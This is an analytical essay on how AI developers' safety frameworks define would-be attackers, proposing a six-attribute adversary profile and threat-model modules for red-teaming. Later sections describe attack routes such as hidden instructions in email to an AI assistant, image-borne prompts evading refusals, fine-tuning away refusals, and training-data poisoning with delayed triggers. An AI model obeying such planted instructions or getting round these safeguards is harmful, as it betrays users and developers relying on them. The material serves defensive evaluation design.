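These labels do not form a shared scale. A would-be attacker with an undergraduate degree in chemistry has a basic background by Anthropic's wording, is medium-skilled by Microsoft's, and is probably a novice by OpenAI's. If Microsoft reported that its model gave no real help to medium-skilled actors and OpenAI reported the same about novices, both may have ruled out the same attacker, though a reader might think Microsoft had ruled out a stronger one.

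Magic, a company that builds AI for writing software, gives the most usable description, because two people could read it and design fairly similar tests. A test designer can recruit testers at undergraduate level, give them three months and cap their computing bill at $1 million. The description still leaves room for disagreement, since the policy gives no figure for the "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, and $1 million will buy more work from a model as prices fall.

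The labels "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" don't specify an attacker's budget. Zhang illustrates the problem with the number of tries an evaluator gives a model. "Pass@5" is the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds, and "pass@100" is the same for a hundred tries. If a model completes some step of an attack in 5% of tries, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, and its pass@100 is over 99%. An attacker with Magic's budget could probably afford far more than a hundred tries, but nobody can say whether a "low-skilled actor" could afford even a hundred. An evaluator may therefore report either 23% or 99% and claim to have followed the policy.

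Magic's attacker also shows why a laboratory can't simply reuse RAND's grades to classify people who misuse a model. This attacker has the time and money of an OC3 operation but works alone and has the skills of a student. Grading them as OC3, or as OC1 or OC2, would hide the reason they are a concern, which is that an amateur with this much money can buy a great deal of help from a machine.

Meta's cyber wording describes the task rather than the person doing it. The task is finding something that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, and that the model makes much cheaper or faster to find. This resembles the Common Criteria's approach of rating the attack. Two months earlier, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, described different Meta thresholds based on outcomes, such as an automated break-in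 to a company network that follows best practice.

Rating the job avoids guessing who the attacker is. This makes sense for a fully automated attack, because the human may do little beyond deciding to start it. It is less useful when the human still does much of the work. A team testing the safeguards also needs to know what sort of user to imitate.

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker in either field, and Anthropic does not describe one for cyberattacks. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have mostly not published such descriptions, and he names DeepSeek and MiniMax.

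His study was a master's project that covers only the wording of public policies, so it can't show what developers tell their testers in private. A company might write "low-skilled" in its policy and give its evaluators a detailed description. But several of the same developers publicly promise realistic tests. OpenAI says it tries to approximate the high end of what attackers would get out of a model, and Microsoft says its testers' resources should be extrapolated to those available to real actors. Outsiders can't check either promise without knowing who the actors are.

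*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar vagueness about harm. It scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores involve judgment, and a young industry would probably do badly against nuclear standards. But Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the industry's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores. When a policy is vague about both the attacker and the harm, the developer has a lot of freedom to decide that its model has not crossed the threshold.

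Zhang's own remedy is to grade six attributes of the attacker separately.

### How the wording changes the safeguards

One company has promised extra safeguards if its model helps "an individual with introductory biology experience", and another if its model helps "an expert". If a new model halved the time a trained virologist needs for a difficult project but didn't help beginners, only the second company would have to add the safeguards.

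The wording also determines which experiments count as evidence. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered biosecurity questions, some using several AI models and others only an internet search. The group with the models was about four times as accurate. This is strong evidence for a threshold about novices, at least for answering questions, but very little evidence for one about experts, who may already know the answers.

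Some attackers are much harder to imitate than others, since a company can recruit undergraduates for an experiment but not a government weapons programme. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs". It warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. Developers therefore have an awkward incentive to name only weak attackers, which they can test for cheaply and with a clear result. A developer that names a strong attacker may have to add safeguards because it can't show they are unnecessary.

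According to the Frontier Model Forum, most cyberattack thresholds concern people with little expertise who carry out sophisticated attacks with a model's help, or attacks that a model carries out by itself. Developers generally set no threshold for what highly skilled, well-resourced groups might do with a model, even though the Forum says those groups may be able to cause the greatest harm.

There is a reasonable case for this. A model may add little to what such groups can already do, and the Forum suggests that they may care more about international norms. Unskilled people also far outnumber elite teams, so a small improvement for each could add up to a large increase in attacks. But the policies mostly leave out the case where a model slightly improves a group that is already close to causing a disaster, which could matter more than a large improvement for people who are nowhere near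 it.

The description should affect which safeguards a developer adds, as well as when. If the worry is thousands of beginners, training the model to refuse their basic questions helps. An expert's questions look much like ordinary research, so refusing them would also block legitimate scientists. Against experts, a developer might do better to check who its users are and watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations. A red team that imitates beginners would tell the developer little about whether those checks work.

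Even a precise description doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on it. Under its 2026 framework, Google DeepMind can proceed with a model that has crossed a misuse threshold if it applies the recommended security level or "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because competitors with similar models have no stronger security. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the revision but criticizes it for still relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

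### Whether the people who want the weapon could steal the model

A laboratory has to consider both kinds of tier when deciding how well to guard the weights of a model that could help people build weapons, because the safeguards against misuse become irrelevant if the weights are stolen.

Google DeepMind has published an argument that connects the two. A model reaches the company's threshold for CBRN weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company accepts that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, since some of these weapons are hard to defend against. But it argues that the actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal it. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) therefore recommends security level 2 for these models, which is meant to stop OC2 attackers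 but not OC3 ones.

The argument is attractive because security costs money and slows down research, so a company that protected every model against every state would get less done. If the only people who would misuse a model can't steal it, protecting it from more capable thieves looks like a waste.

The weak point is the assumption that whoever steals the weights also uses them. A criminal gang might steal a model and sell copies, or an angry employee might post it online. A terrorist cell with no hacking skills could then get a copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. These cases show that nobody can get weights back once they are public, though they don't show that professional thieves would release what they steal.

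A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 groups are strong enough to attempt the theft, each has a 2% chance of succeeding in a given year, and one successful thief in ten makes the weights public. Each group then has a 0.2% chance per year of causing a release. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one release is about 4% in a year and 18% over five years. These results would be the same even if a terrorist cell had no chance of stealing the weights itself.

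The argument holds only if capable thieves rarely pass weights on. This is plausible for states, because a government that published a stolen frontier model would lose its advantage and might reveal how it got in. It could still lend the model to an allied group, however, and the Defense Science Board has warned that states lend attack methods to criminal proxies. Criminals would want to be paid and might not ask what a buyer was planning. An insider who believes that AI should belong to everyone would have a strong reason to publish the weights. RAND's grades can't show how likely thieves are to pass weights on, because they don't account for attackers' motives.

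The argument can also fail without any handover. "Low to medium resourced" describes resources in general, but stealing weights and building a biological weapon take different skills. A model could greatly help a talented hacker who knows no biology, and such a hacker is also one of the likelier thieves. Google DeepMind's reasoning works best if people who are weak in biology are usually weak in computer security too, but Google DeepMind offers no evidence that they are.

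The boundary between the groups is also unclear. RAND lists well-resourced terrorist organisations among its OC3 attackers, and some of them might want a weapon. Whether the argument applies to them depends on whether they count as "medium resourced", a phrase Google DeepMind did not define in 2025. A lone insider with almost no money is low-resourced by any ordinary standard, but RAND's definition still counts them as an OC3 threat because of their access.

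Google DeepMind revised the framework on 17 April 2026, four days before the cut-off for Zhang's survey, but the survey used the earlier edition. The new edition repeats the argument almost word for word but raises the recommended security level from 2 to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state. These measures include background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk, and red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers.

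This change is sensible, though it does not fit well with the argument beside it. Insiders and well-resourced criminals make up most of OC3. If the company were satisfied that OC3 attackers hardly matter for these models, it would have little reason to add defences against them. In practice, the new level answers part of the objection about theft and release, because it covers two of the most likely sources of a leak. The new level is not meant to stop states, and it is not equivalent to level 3, which Google DeepMind says may add controls to stop any one person from getting access alone and to prevent data from leaving.

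The company again recommends level 2+ for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, but for a different reason. It accepts that well-resourced states might be interested in them, though it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. It recommends level 3 for models that speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could fully replace its research teams. These levels are higher because the attackers most able to steal the weights would also gain a lot from them, since they could use the models to build still more powerful ones.

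A better defence of modest security for weapons-related models is that theft adds little if equally capable models are already free to download. Google DeepMind says it may adjust its recommendations if other public models have similar abilities and weaker protection. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. If that holds, strong security would keep a dangerous ability from terrorists for months rather than decades, unless open-weight developers hold back their most dangerous models. Those months may still be valuable if governments use them to prepare.

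## Building an adversary profile from separate attributes

Zhang proposes grading adversaries on six separate attributes instead of using labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". The attributes are skill with AI models, knowledge of the field in which the attacker wants to do harm, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He took them from earlier work on weapons and hacking, including RAND's definitions of operational capacity. Like Sandia, he leaves out names and affiliations.

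| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Types requests into existing services | Runs and controls their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Does what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | No relevant knowledge | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out work and fixes problems alone | Intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
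| Organizational capacity (C) | One person, or a cluster of 2 to 4 | About 4 to 12 people with an informal leader | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 30 to 100 people under central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Purpose-built resources of their own | Large, lasting facilities | No such tier |
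| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

The matrix comes from a master's capstone submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026 and is not a validated standard. Zhang checked it against thirteen conditions from a published method for designing taxonomies (for example, that tiers should not overlap) and judged that it met them all. He does not report a trial in which anyone else used it.

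### Skill, knowledge, organisation and infrastructure

For four of the six attributes, Zhang derived the tiers mainly from existing theories and classifications.

Technical sophistication means skill with AI models, not with computers in general. Its tiers were adapted from STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats, and compared with the content of AI courses. The step from S1 to S2 matters a great deal to a developer because an S1 attacker uses an online service, where the company can watch for misuse and ban the account, while an S2 attacker can download an open-weight model and run it without any company monitoring its use.

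Prior domain knowledge is what the attacker already knows about a field, such as microbiology or hacking, without help from AI. Its tiers draw on a five-stage model of how people acquire skills and on research into tacit knowledge, the know-how that written instructions can't convey. Zhang cites work by Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that a lack of tacit knowledge held back weapons programmes. She separates experts from "sub-experts", who have advanced theoretical training but no practical experience of weapons development. A doctorate alone therefore doesn't put someone in the top tier. The grade applies to only one field, since an excellent microbiologist may know nothing about hacking.

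Each organisation tier adds one property: a leader, then defined roles, then central command, then a memory that survives when members leave. The middle tiers follow Kilberg's classification of terrorist groups, which Kilberg applied to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. The head-counts are weaker because Zhang gives no source for them and neighbouring tiers share endpoints, so a group of four could be C1 or C2. RAND's OC3 team of ten experienced professionals would be C2 by size, but C3 by structure if it has a manager and defined roles.

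Infrastructure covers equipment and access that the attacker already has, while money covers what the attacker could still buy. A rich group without equipment or expertise, which would look weak on Sandia's matrix, gets a low infrastructure tier (I) and a high money tier (F). The infrastructure tiers depend first on whether the attacker can access restricted resources, then on whether the attacker controls them, and then on how large those resources are. A scientist who uses a university laboratory is at I2, because the university can withdraw access. Someone with a private laboratory is at I3.

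### Forty cells and the price of an attack

The money tiers are based on data, but most of it is about cheap attacks. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) used court documents and press reports to estimate what 40 cells spent on attacks between 1994 and 2013. The cells were behind 49 plots, the best documented of 123 in Western Europe.

Ten of the cells spent less than $1,000, including three whose plots ended before they had spent anything. Twenty spent between $1,000 and $10,000, five spent between $10,000 and $20,000, and three spent more than $20,000. Oftedal could not estimate spending for the other two. The cells fall on both sides of the $1,000 boundary, but these figures can't show whether the higher boundaries belong at $50,000, $1 million and $10 million.

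Zhang relies on individual cases for the higher tiers, with costs in 2026 dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000, which puts them in F3. The sarin programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, cost about $69 million and is his main example for F5, a tier he otherwise associates with states. He calls that tier a preliminary attempt because evidence about expensive operations is scarce.

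These cases mix the cost of running an organisation with the cost of a single attack. The example for F4 is Conti, a ransomware gang that reportedly spent $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services, while the examples for F1 and F2 are mostly costs of a single attack. RAND avoids this problem by grading only operations.

Attackers may also have been able to spend more than they did. Oftedal mentions press reports that one of the 2005 London bombers left £121,000 in a bank account. The bombing was not among the three plots that cost more than $20,000, so a rater would grade him F2 at most based on spending, but F3 based on the bank balance. The money may have come from tax fraud by a relative, so he may never have been free to use it. In almost a third of the cases, though, there was evidence that the cell or its members were short of money, and for those cells spending is probably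 a fair guide to what they had.

Oftedal's estimates leave out living costs and the cost of the training camps that larger networks paid for. For plots that failed early, they count only the money already spent. One such plot, a planned attack on the US embassy in Paris, had a budget of up to $50,000. A developer who sets a red team's budget from past spending may therefore set it too low.

### How long attackers prepare

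For the time attribute, Zhang combines data on terrorism cases and computer break-ins. The terrorism data comes from *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021), which studied what terrorists did before their attacks. According to Zhang, 272 of 1,360 cases had usable timing information. A quarter of those attackers planned for up to 20 days, a quarter for 21 to 95, a quarter for 96 to 285, and the rest for longer. About 5% planned for less than a day.

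He also writes that the interquartile range, which should contain the middle half of the cases, runs from 20 to about 95 days, but by his own quartiles it runs from about 20 to 285 days. Someone designing a test from the wrong figure could conclude that a three-month exercise allows as much time as three-quarters of these attackers took, when it allows as much as only about half of them took.

The cases are also a selected group. The archived dataset, ICPSR's *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, draws on cases that the US government designated as terrorism between 1980 and 2016. Four-fifths of them lacked usable dates, and the plots that investigators could reconstruct may not be typical.

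Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measured how long intruders were inside a network before somebody noticed. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted up to a week, 20% lasted 8 to 30 days, 27% lasted from a month to six months, and 12% lasted longer.

Zhang acknowledges that one dataset measures preparation time and the other measures time after the break-in. The second, from Mandiant, also depends on how quickly the defender catches the intruder. An intruder who prepared for a year and was caught on the third day would count as a three-day case, even though their patience should be graded T5. The Mandiant figures are therefore weak evidence of how much time attackers are willing to spend.

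He divided the short end of the scale into two tiers mainly because AI might let attackers work much faster, not because of either dataset.

### Two attackers in six grades

A complete profile is a vector, or a list of six grades in a fixed order. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, so there are 5^5 × 4, or 12,500, possible profiles. An author who is unsure can give a range, such as T1–T3 for anyone who will spend up to a month.

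Zhang works through two examples. In the first, a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology works alone for several months, with little money and access to a shared university laboratory. Zhang grades this person [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. In the second, five criminals with an informal leader want a quick profit. They have moderate funds but know little about their targets, and their profile is [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2].

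He argues that an AI model would help these attackers in different ways. The researcher already knows the field, so a model would be more useful for planning than for teaching the basics. The criminals would gain more from using it to fill gaps in their knowledge. A test that asked the model only factual questions would better measure its help to the criminals than to the researcher, though a policy might describe both as "moderately capable".

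The researcher has higher grades for knowledge and time, and the group has higher grades for everything else. Neither ranks above the other, because that would require being at least as strong on all six attributes. An ordering that can leave some pairs unranked like this is called a partial order. Adding up the tier numbers would put the group ahead by 15 to 13, but that assumes its extra money makes up for the months it isn't willing to wait.

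Most pairs of profiles cannot be ranked. Suppose we pick two profiles at random. For each of the five attributes with five tiers, the second profile is at least as high as the first in 15 of the 25 combinations of grades. For infrastructure, which has four tiers, it is at least as high in 10 of 16. The chance that it is at least as high on every attribute is therefore (15/25)^5 × 10/16, or about 4.9%. The reverse is equally likely, so about 9.7% of pairs can be ranked, ignoring identical pairs. The share is probably higher among real attackers, because those with a lot of money often have skilled colleagues and good equipment too.

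### When one result covers another attacker

If a defence withstands one attacker, it would be useful to know which others it would withstand. Zhang doesn't address this, so the answer here is an inference from his matrix.

A profile covers another if it is at least as high on every attribute. If a defence holds against one profile, we can reasonably presume that it would hold against every profile that one covers. Suppose a red team imitates [S3, P3, C2, I3, F3, T4] and fails to break the defence. This profile takes the higher of the researcher's and the criminals' grades on each attribute, so it covers both. If the team had imitated only the criminals, its failure would not show whether the defence holds against the researcher, who has months instead of days.

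Conversely, if the criminals can break in, an attacker who is at least as strong on every attribute presumably can too.

The number of profiles one test covers is the product of its tier numbers. The criminals' profile covers 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 profiles, including itself, and the combined profile covers 648. But the combined profile is stronger than either attacker the developer was worried about. If a team testing with that profile gets in, the developer still doesn't know whether the researcher or the criminals could have.

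All of this assumes that extra resources never make an attacker weaker. Oftedal's data gives some reason to doubt that. It shows that 53% of self-financed cells carried out their attacks, compared with 21% of cells that received outside support. These percentages match 10 of 19 cells and 4 of 19, so chance may explain part of the gap. Oftedal suggests that self-financed cells were harder to detect because they had no financial links to known terrorists, and that their plots were simpler.

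A strong attacker can often avoid this problem by behaving like a weak one, for example by sending one person and leaving its money unspent. This isn't always possible, because a group the police already know about can't make itself unknown. But being known affects whether the attacker reaches the laboratory more than whether the laboratory's own defences would stop it.

The red team must also have used the resources in its profile and tried simple methods as well as elaborate ones. Ten experts who spend three months on an elaborate attack may never try an obvious password that a beginner would guess early on. Their failure would then be poor evidence that beginners would fail too.

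Wide tiers cause a similar problem. A team with $2,000 and an attacker with $45,000 are both at F2, but the attacker can buy far more. The team should therefore have resources near the top of its tiers, or the report should state the actual amounts. Open-ended tiers have no top. A team with $11 million and seven months is at F5 and T5, as is a state that spends $1 billion over several years, so the team's failure wouldn't show much about whether the state would succeed.

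The two attackers must also match in ways that the six grades don't record, such as their goal, target and starting access. Their knowledge must be in the same field, so a P4 hacker doesn't cover a P3 microbiologist despite the higher grade. Even comparing the knowledge of Zhang's two examples is therefore doubtful, because one concerns biology and the other hacking.

An adversary profile does not record how many attackers there are, and a defence that stops almost every beginner may still fail if thousands of them try.

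This reasoning doesn't apply to uplift, because a model may help beginners more than experts. A finding of no uplift for a strong profile therefore doesn't carry over to the weaker profiles it covers. To measure uplift, a developer has to test people with different levels of knowledge separately.

### Whether the grades fit the descriptions

Some of the grades in Zhang's examples don't match his definitions. He places the researcher at S2, the tier for people who run their own models, but describes them as having minimal experience beyond basic consumer interfaces, which matches S1.

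Zhang grades the criminals' infrastructure I3, the tier for people who own and control it, but describes it as rented. A provider can end a rental, so I3 looks too high. I1 may fit better, because it includes computing power that anyone can buy, while I2 is for restricted resources. Zhang also grades the group's fluency with AI S3 but describes it as "intermediate", his name for S2.

At least three of the twelve grades are therefore questionable, in examples chosen by the scale's designer. Correcting them would still leave neither attacker ranked above the other, but it would change the tests. A red team imitating an S1 researcher has to use the company's service and risk a ban, while one imitating an S2 researcher can run a model in private.

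The matrix exposes gaps in other people's descriptions of attackers. The attacker in Magic's policy, with three months and $1 million of computing, is at T4, and at C1 if working alone. But the policy doesn't specify infrastructure or skill with AI models, so a rater would have to guess I and S or leave them blank. The money rating is also ambiguous, because $1 million falls exactly on the boundary between F3 and F4.

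A good test of the definitions would be to have several people separately grade the same twenty descriptions and compare the results. Small disagreements on individual attributes add up. If two raters agree on each of the six attributes 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce the same vector only 53% of the time (0.9^6). At 80% agreement, the figure is 26%.

The comparison should also account for agreement by chance. Suppose two raters each put 80% of attackers in C1 and 20% in C2. If they graded at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agreed on 76%, they would have achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement over chance (8 of 32 percentage points). Statisticians call this fraction Cohen's kappa.

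Agreeing on which attributes to grade would not be enough. Zhang cites a study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon of six agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social conduct. The correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in what they chose to assess accounted for 38% of the divergence. This supports Zhang's argument for a shared set of attributes, but such a set would not have removed the other 62%, which had different causes.

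### Other ways to divide up attackers

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a breakdown by Rose and colleagues for the biological misuse of AI. As Zhang describes it, they separate individuals from groups and grade each on AI research, training large models, customising models and biological research. This splits Zhang's single S attribute into three. The split would help with rating someone who can follow a guide to customise an existing model but couldn't train one from scratch, since Zhang puts both abilities in S4. The dimensions Zhang lists don't include money, time or equipment, so a rater who used only those dimensions would not distinguish a scientist with a free weekend from one with a free year.

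CSET's assessment of AI and biological risk classifies adversaries by scientific knowledge alone. This approach is simple and suits questions about uplift, where knowledge may matter most. CSET also notes that a chatbot might attract people who had assumed biological weapons were beyond them, just by making the work seem easier. This would not change any grade in Zhang's matrix, because he grades what attackers can do, not whether they want to try.

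STIX has fields for an attacker's type, such as criminal or terrorist; their role, such as sponsor or malware author; and their sophistication, rated on the scale that Zhang borrowed. These labels are meant for exchanging reports about known attackers, and a test designer can't work out from a label like "terrorist" how many people to hire.

RAND's grades remain better for the strongest attackers. In Zhang's matrix, OC4 and OC5 operations would both be at T5, probably at I4, and possibly at C5. The main difference would be one tier of money, even though their budgets differ a hundredfold. Zhang's matrix is more useful for weaker attackers with an unusual mix of strengths, such as his example of a small cell of extremists with little money or equipment but good knowledge and plenty of patience.

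### From 12,500 profiles to a handful

Nobody can run 12,500 tests, so developers who want to compare results need a small library of profiles that they all use. Merging tiers doesn't reduce the number enough, because three tiers for each of the six attributes would still produce 3^6, or 729, profiles, and two tiers would produce 64.

A library has to start from a particular kind of harm. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only individuals and very small groups who try to cause an epidemic. It also names other threats that need separate analysis, including state programmes. Naming them is good practice because readers can see which attackers the results don't cover.

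The author can then drop combinations for which nobody can give a plausible example, such as an institution of more than 100 people with less than $1,000. Among the remaining profiles, the most useful for testing defences are those that no other profile covers, since a defence that holds against them presumably also holds against the rest. A few weaker profiles that are easy to imitate are also worth adding, partly to show whether a beginner could get in too.

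An invented library for computer attacks might look like this.

| Profile | Vector | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | [S1, P1, C1, I1, F1, T3] | Probably the most numerous, and cheap to imitate |
| Lone security specialist | [S1, P4, C1, I2, F1, T4] | Knows the field but has little money or skill with AI |
| Lone AI specialist | [S4, P2, C1, I1, F3, T4] | Can retrain a model but knows little about hacking |
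| Small criminal group | [S2, P2, C2, I1, F3, T2] | Has money but wants quick results |
| Large criminal organisation | [S3, P4, C4, I3, F4, T5] | Covers every other profile here except the AI specialist |

If a defence holds against the large organisation and the AI specialist, the developer can presume it holds against all five, given the assumptions above. The organisation's profile covers 2,880 of the 12,500 profiles, or 23%. A profile with the top grade on everything would cover all of them, but no developer could hire that team, and a defence that failed against it might still be good enough against everyone else. This library therefore leaves out the most capable states, and anyone who uses it should disclose that omission.

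When a real attacker falls between two profiles, the developer should use one that is at least as strong as the attacker on every attribute, even if another looks more similar. Suppose the developer is worried about a small criminal group like the one in the table, but one that will work for two months instead of a week. The small group's profile matches it on five of the six attributes, but a defence that holds for a week may not hold for two months. The large organisation's profile covers this group, though it costs much more to imitate.

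Some attackers fit none of the five profiles. For example, an AI specialist who works alone for a year has more time than the AI specialist in the table and more skill with models than the large organisation. The developer would have to add a profile, run a special test or accept the gap. The gap is easy to see in the full matrix, where every attacker has a place, but a developer using a library of five may choose the nearest profile and not notice the difference. Developers may also tune their defences to the five attackers they expect to be tested against.

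## Adding the attacker's access, goal and target

An adversary profile describes attackers before they choose a victim. The small criminal group in the invented library has 4 to 12 people, $50,000 to $1 million and up to a week, but that isn't enough to plan a test. The group might already have an employee's password or might start with no access, and it might want model weights, customer records or a chatbot's help.

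A threat model therefore needs four more parts, or modules, which an author can change without touching the profile:

- Starting access is what the attacker can already use or reach, such as an ordinary account.
- Knowledge of the system is what the attacker knows about how the model and its defences work.
- The goal is what the attacker wants to achieve.
- The target component is the part of the system under attack, such as the model, its filters, a connected mailbox or the servers that store the weights.

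### One profile in four tests

The same criminal group fits very different tests.

| Starting access | Knowledge | Goal | Target component | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Only what the chatbot replies | Help with a break-in | A chatbot and its filters | Safeguard red-teaming |
| The ability to email a company's staff | The company uses an AI assistant to read email | Customer records | The assistant | A test of whether the assistant follows a stranger's instructions |
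| An employee's login | Internal documents | The model's weights | Storage servers | Security red-teaming |
| A downloaded open-weight model | The model's design and weights | Help with a break-in | None, since the group already controls the model | A measurement of uplift |

The second row resembles a case that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, in which a scammer hides instructions in an email and the recipient's AI assistant follows them. The scammer has no account on the assistant, so a threat model that listed only account types would omit this attacker.

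A good result in one row is little evidence about the others, and even a small change of target can change the result. When Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts text and images, the model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the instructions were in an image. Testing only the text input would have made the model look much safer than it was.

An attack's success also depends on the version of the model. More than 90% of the strongest attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5, but fewer than 23% succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. These rates cover only GPT-Red's strongest attacks, so they don't show how often a typical attack works.

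Five grades of access, three of knowledge, four goals and five target components would give 300 combinations for each profile, though many would make no sense. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest starting with possible real-world harms and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them. They note that the same model poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a similar order of work, in which the company models threats before an exercise and decides what to test first based on the model's expected abilities, earlier problems and likely uses.

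### Which defences each grade of access removes

Access to a model ranges from an ordinary account to a private copy of the weights. The table shows what usually happens to a developer's defences at five levels of access.

| Starting access | Defences that weaken or disappear | Defences that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | None | Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans |
| Vetted account with fewer restrictions | Some refusals and filters | Identity checks, monitoring and bans |
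| Fine-tuning access, meaning permission to retrain a copy on the provider's servers | Refusals | Checks on the training data, filters, monitoring and bans |
| Insider | Whatever the person's job lets them bypass or change | Limits on each employee's permissions, logs and colleagues |
| Possession of open weights | Filters, monitoring and bans at once, and refusals after some retraining | Gaps in the model's own abilities, and obstacles outside the model |

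An invented example shows how much the grade can matter. Suppose a model refuses 90% of an attacker's harmful requests, a filter blocks 90% of the answers that get through, and the company bans the attacker after 20 attempts. If these work independently, each attempt from an ordinary account has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once before the ban (1 − 0.99^20).

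With fine-tuning access, the attacker may be able to train away the refusals. If so, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success before the ban rises to 88%. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter, and no company can ban them, so they will get the answer if the model can produce it.

The ban does a lot of the work here, because even a 1% chance per attempt becomes a near-certainty over hundreds of attempts.

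Vetted accounts make preventing misuse depend less on the model and more on the people who approve users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI was preparing a "trusted access program" for qualifying users. Legitimate security researchers need help that would be risky to give everyone, but an attacker can try to pass as one of them. A red team that receives a vetted account at the start tests the model and the monitoring but not the approval process.

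"Insider" is too broad to be useful by itself. A receptionist and an engineer who maintains the monitoring system are both insiders, so the threat model should list the systems the person can read and the ones they can change.

Developers have the least control over models whose weights are public. They can't fix a flaw in copies that people have already downloaded, and the refusals in those copies may be easy to remove. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 13 open chat models that found their refusal behaviour "notably superficial". Testing whether such a model refuses therefore mostly shows how it would respond to people who won't modify it. Against anyone else, developers have to rely on limits to the model's abilities, or on obstacles such as the difficulty of getting dangerous materials.

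The ranking of the five access grades depends on the attacker's goal, so whoever writes a threat model has to choose the goal first. Open weights give the most freedom to someone who wants harmful help, but that person can only alter their own copy. A saboteur who wants to corrupt the model that millions of other people use would get much further with an engineer's login.

Testers often have more access than the attacker they imitate. OpenAI (2026) says that some cyber evaluations use versions with lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying ability, and that the public versions behave differently. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four outside evaluators can receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and documentation, and can talk to the staff responsible. A report on this kind of test should state both the testers'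 access and the imagined attacker's, because readers may otherwise assume they are the same.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box knowledge

Security researchers sort attackers into three grades by how much they know about a system. A black-box attacker sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. A white-box attacker knows how it works inside, including the model's design and weights. A grey-box attacker knows only part of this, such as the design but not the weights.

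Attackers with more access often have more knowledge too, but a threat model should record the two separately. A former employee with an ordinary account has the lowest grade of access, but may remember how the filters work. If a bank builds its customer service on an open-weight model, an attacker can know everything about the model (white-box) but nothing about the protections the bank has added (black-box).

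Verma and colleagues apply the terms to access instead. In their usage, black-box access covers typed input and API settings, while white-box access covers full or partial access to the weights, training method or training data. Someone who can slip documents into the training data therefore has white-box access, even if they have never seen the weights. Two organisations that exchange a threat model marked "white-box" could easily mean different things by it.

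A pure black-box attacker may be rare. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, still updated), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes searching research papers and company blogs for details of the target's models. An attacker can use these to pick a similar public model and practise on it. Verma and colleagues describe attacks that researchers developed with full access to open models and then used successfully against ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which they could only query. The companies have since replaced those versions, but the example shows why a threat model should mention any public model that resembles the target.

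An attack may also need different access at different stages. Someone might tamper with training data and, months later, trigger the planted behaviour with an ordinary request. Verma and colleagues classify an attack by the highest level of access it needs at any stage, so this example counts as an attack on training. A red team given only an ordinary account and an untampered model could not reproduce it.

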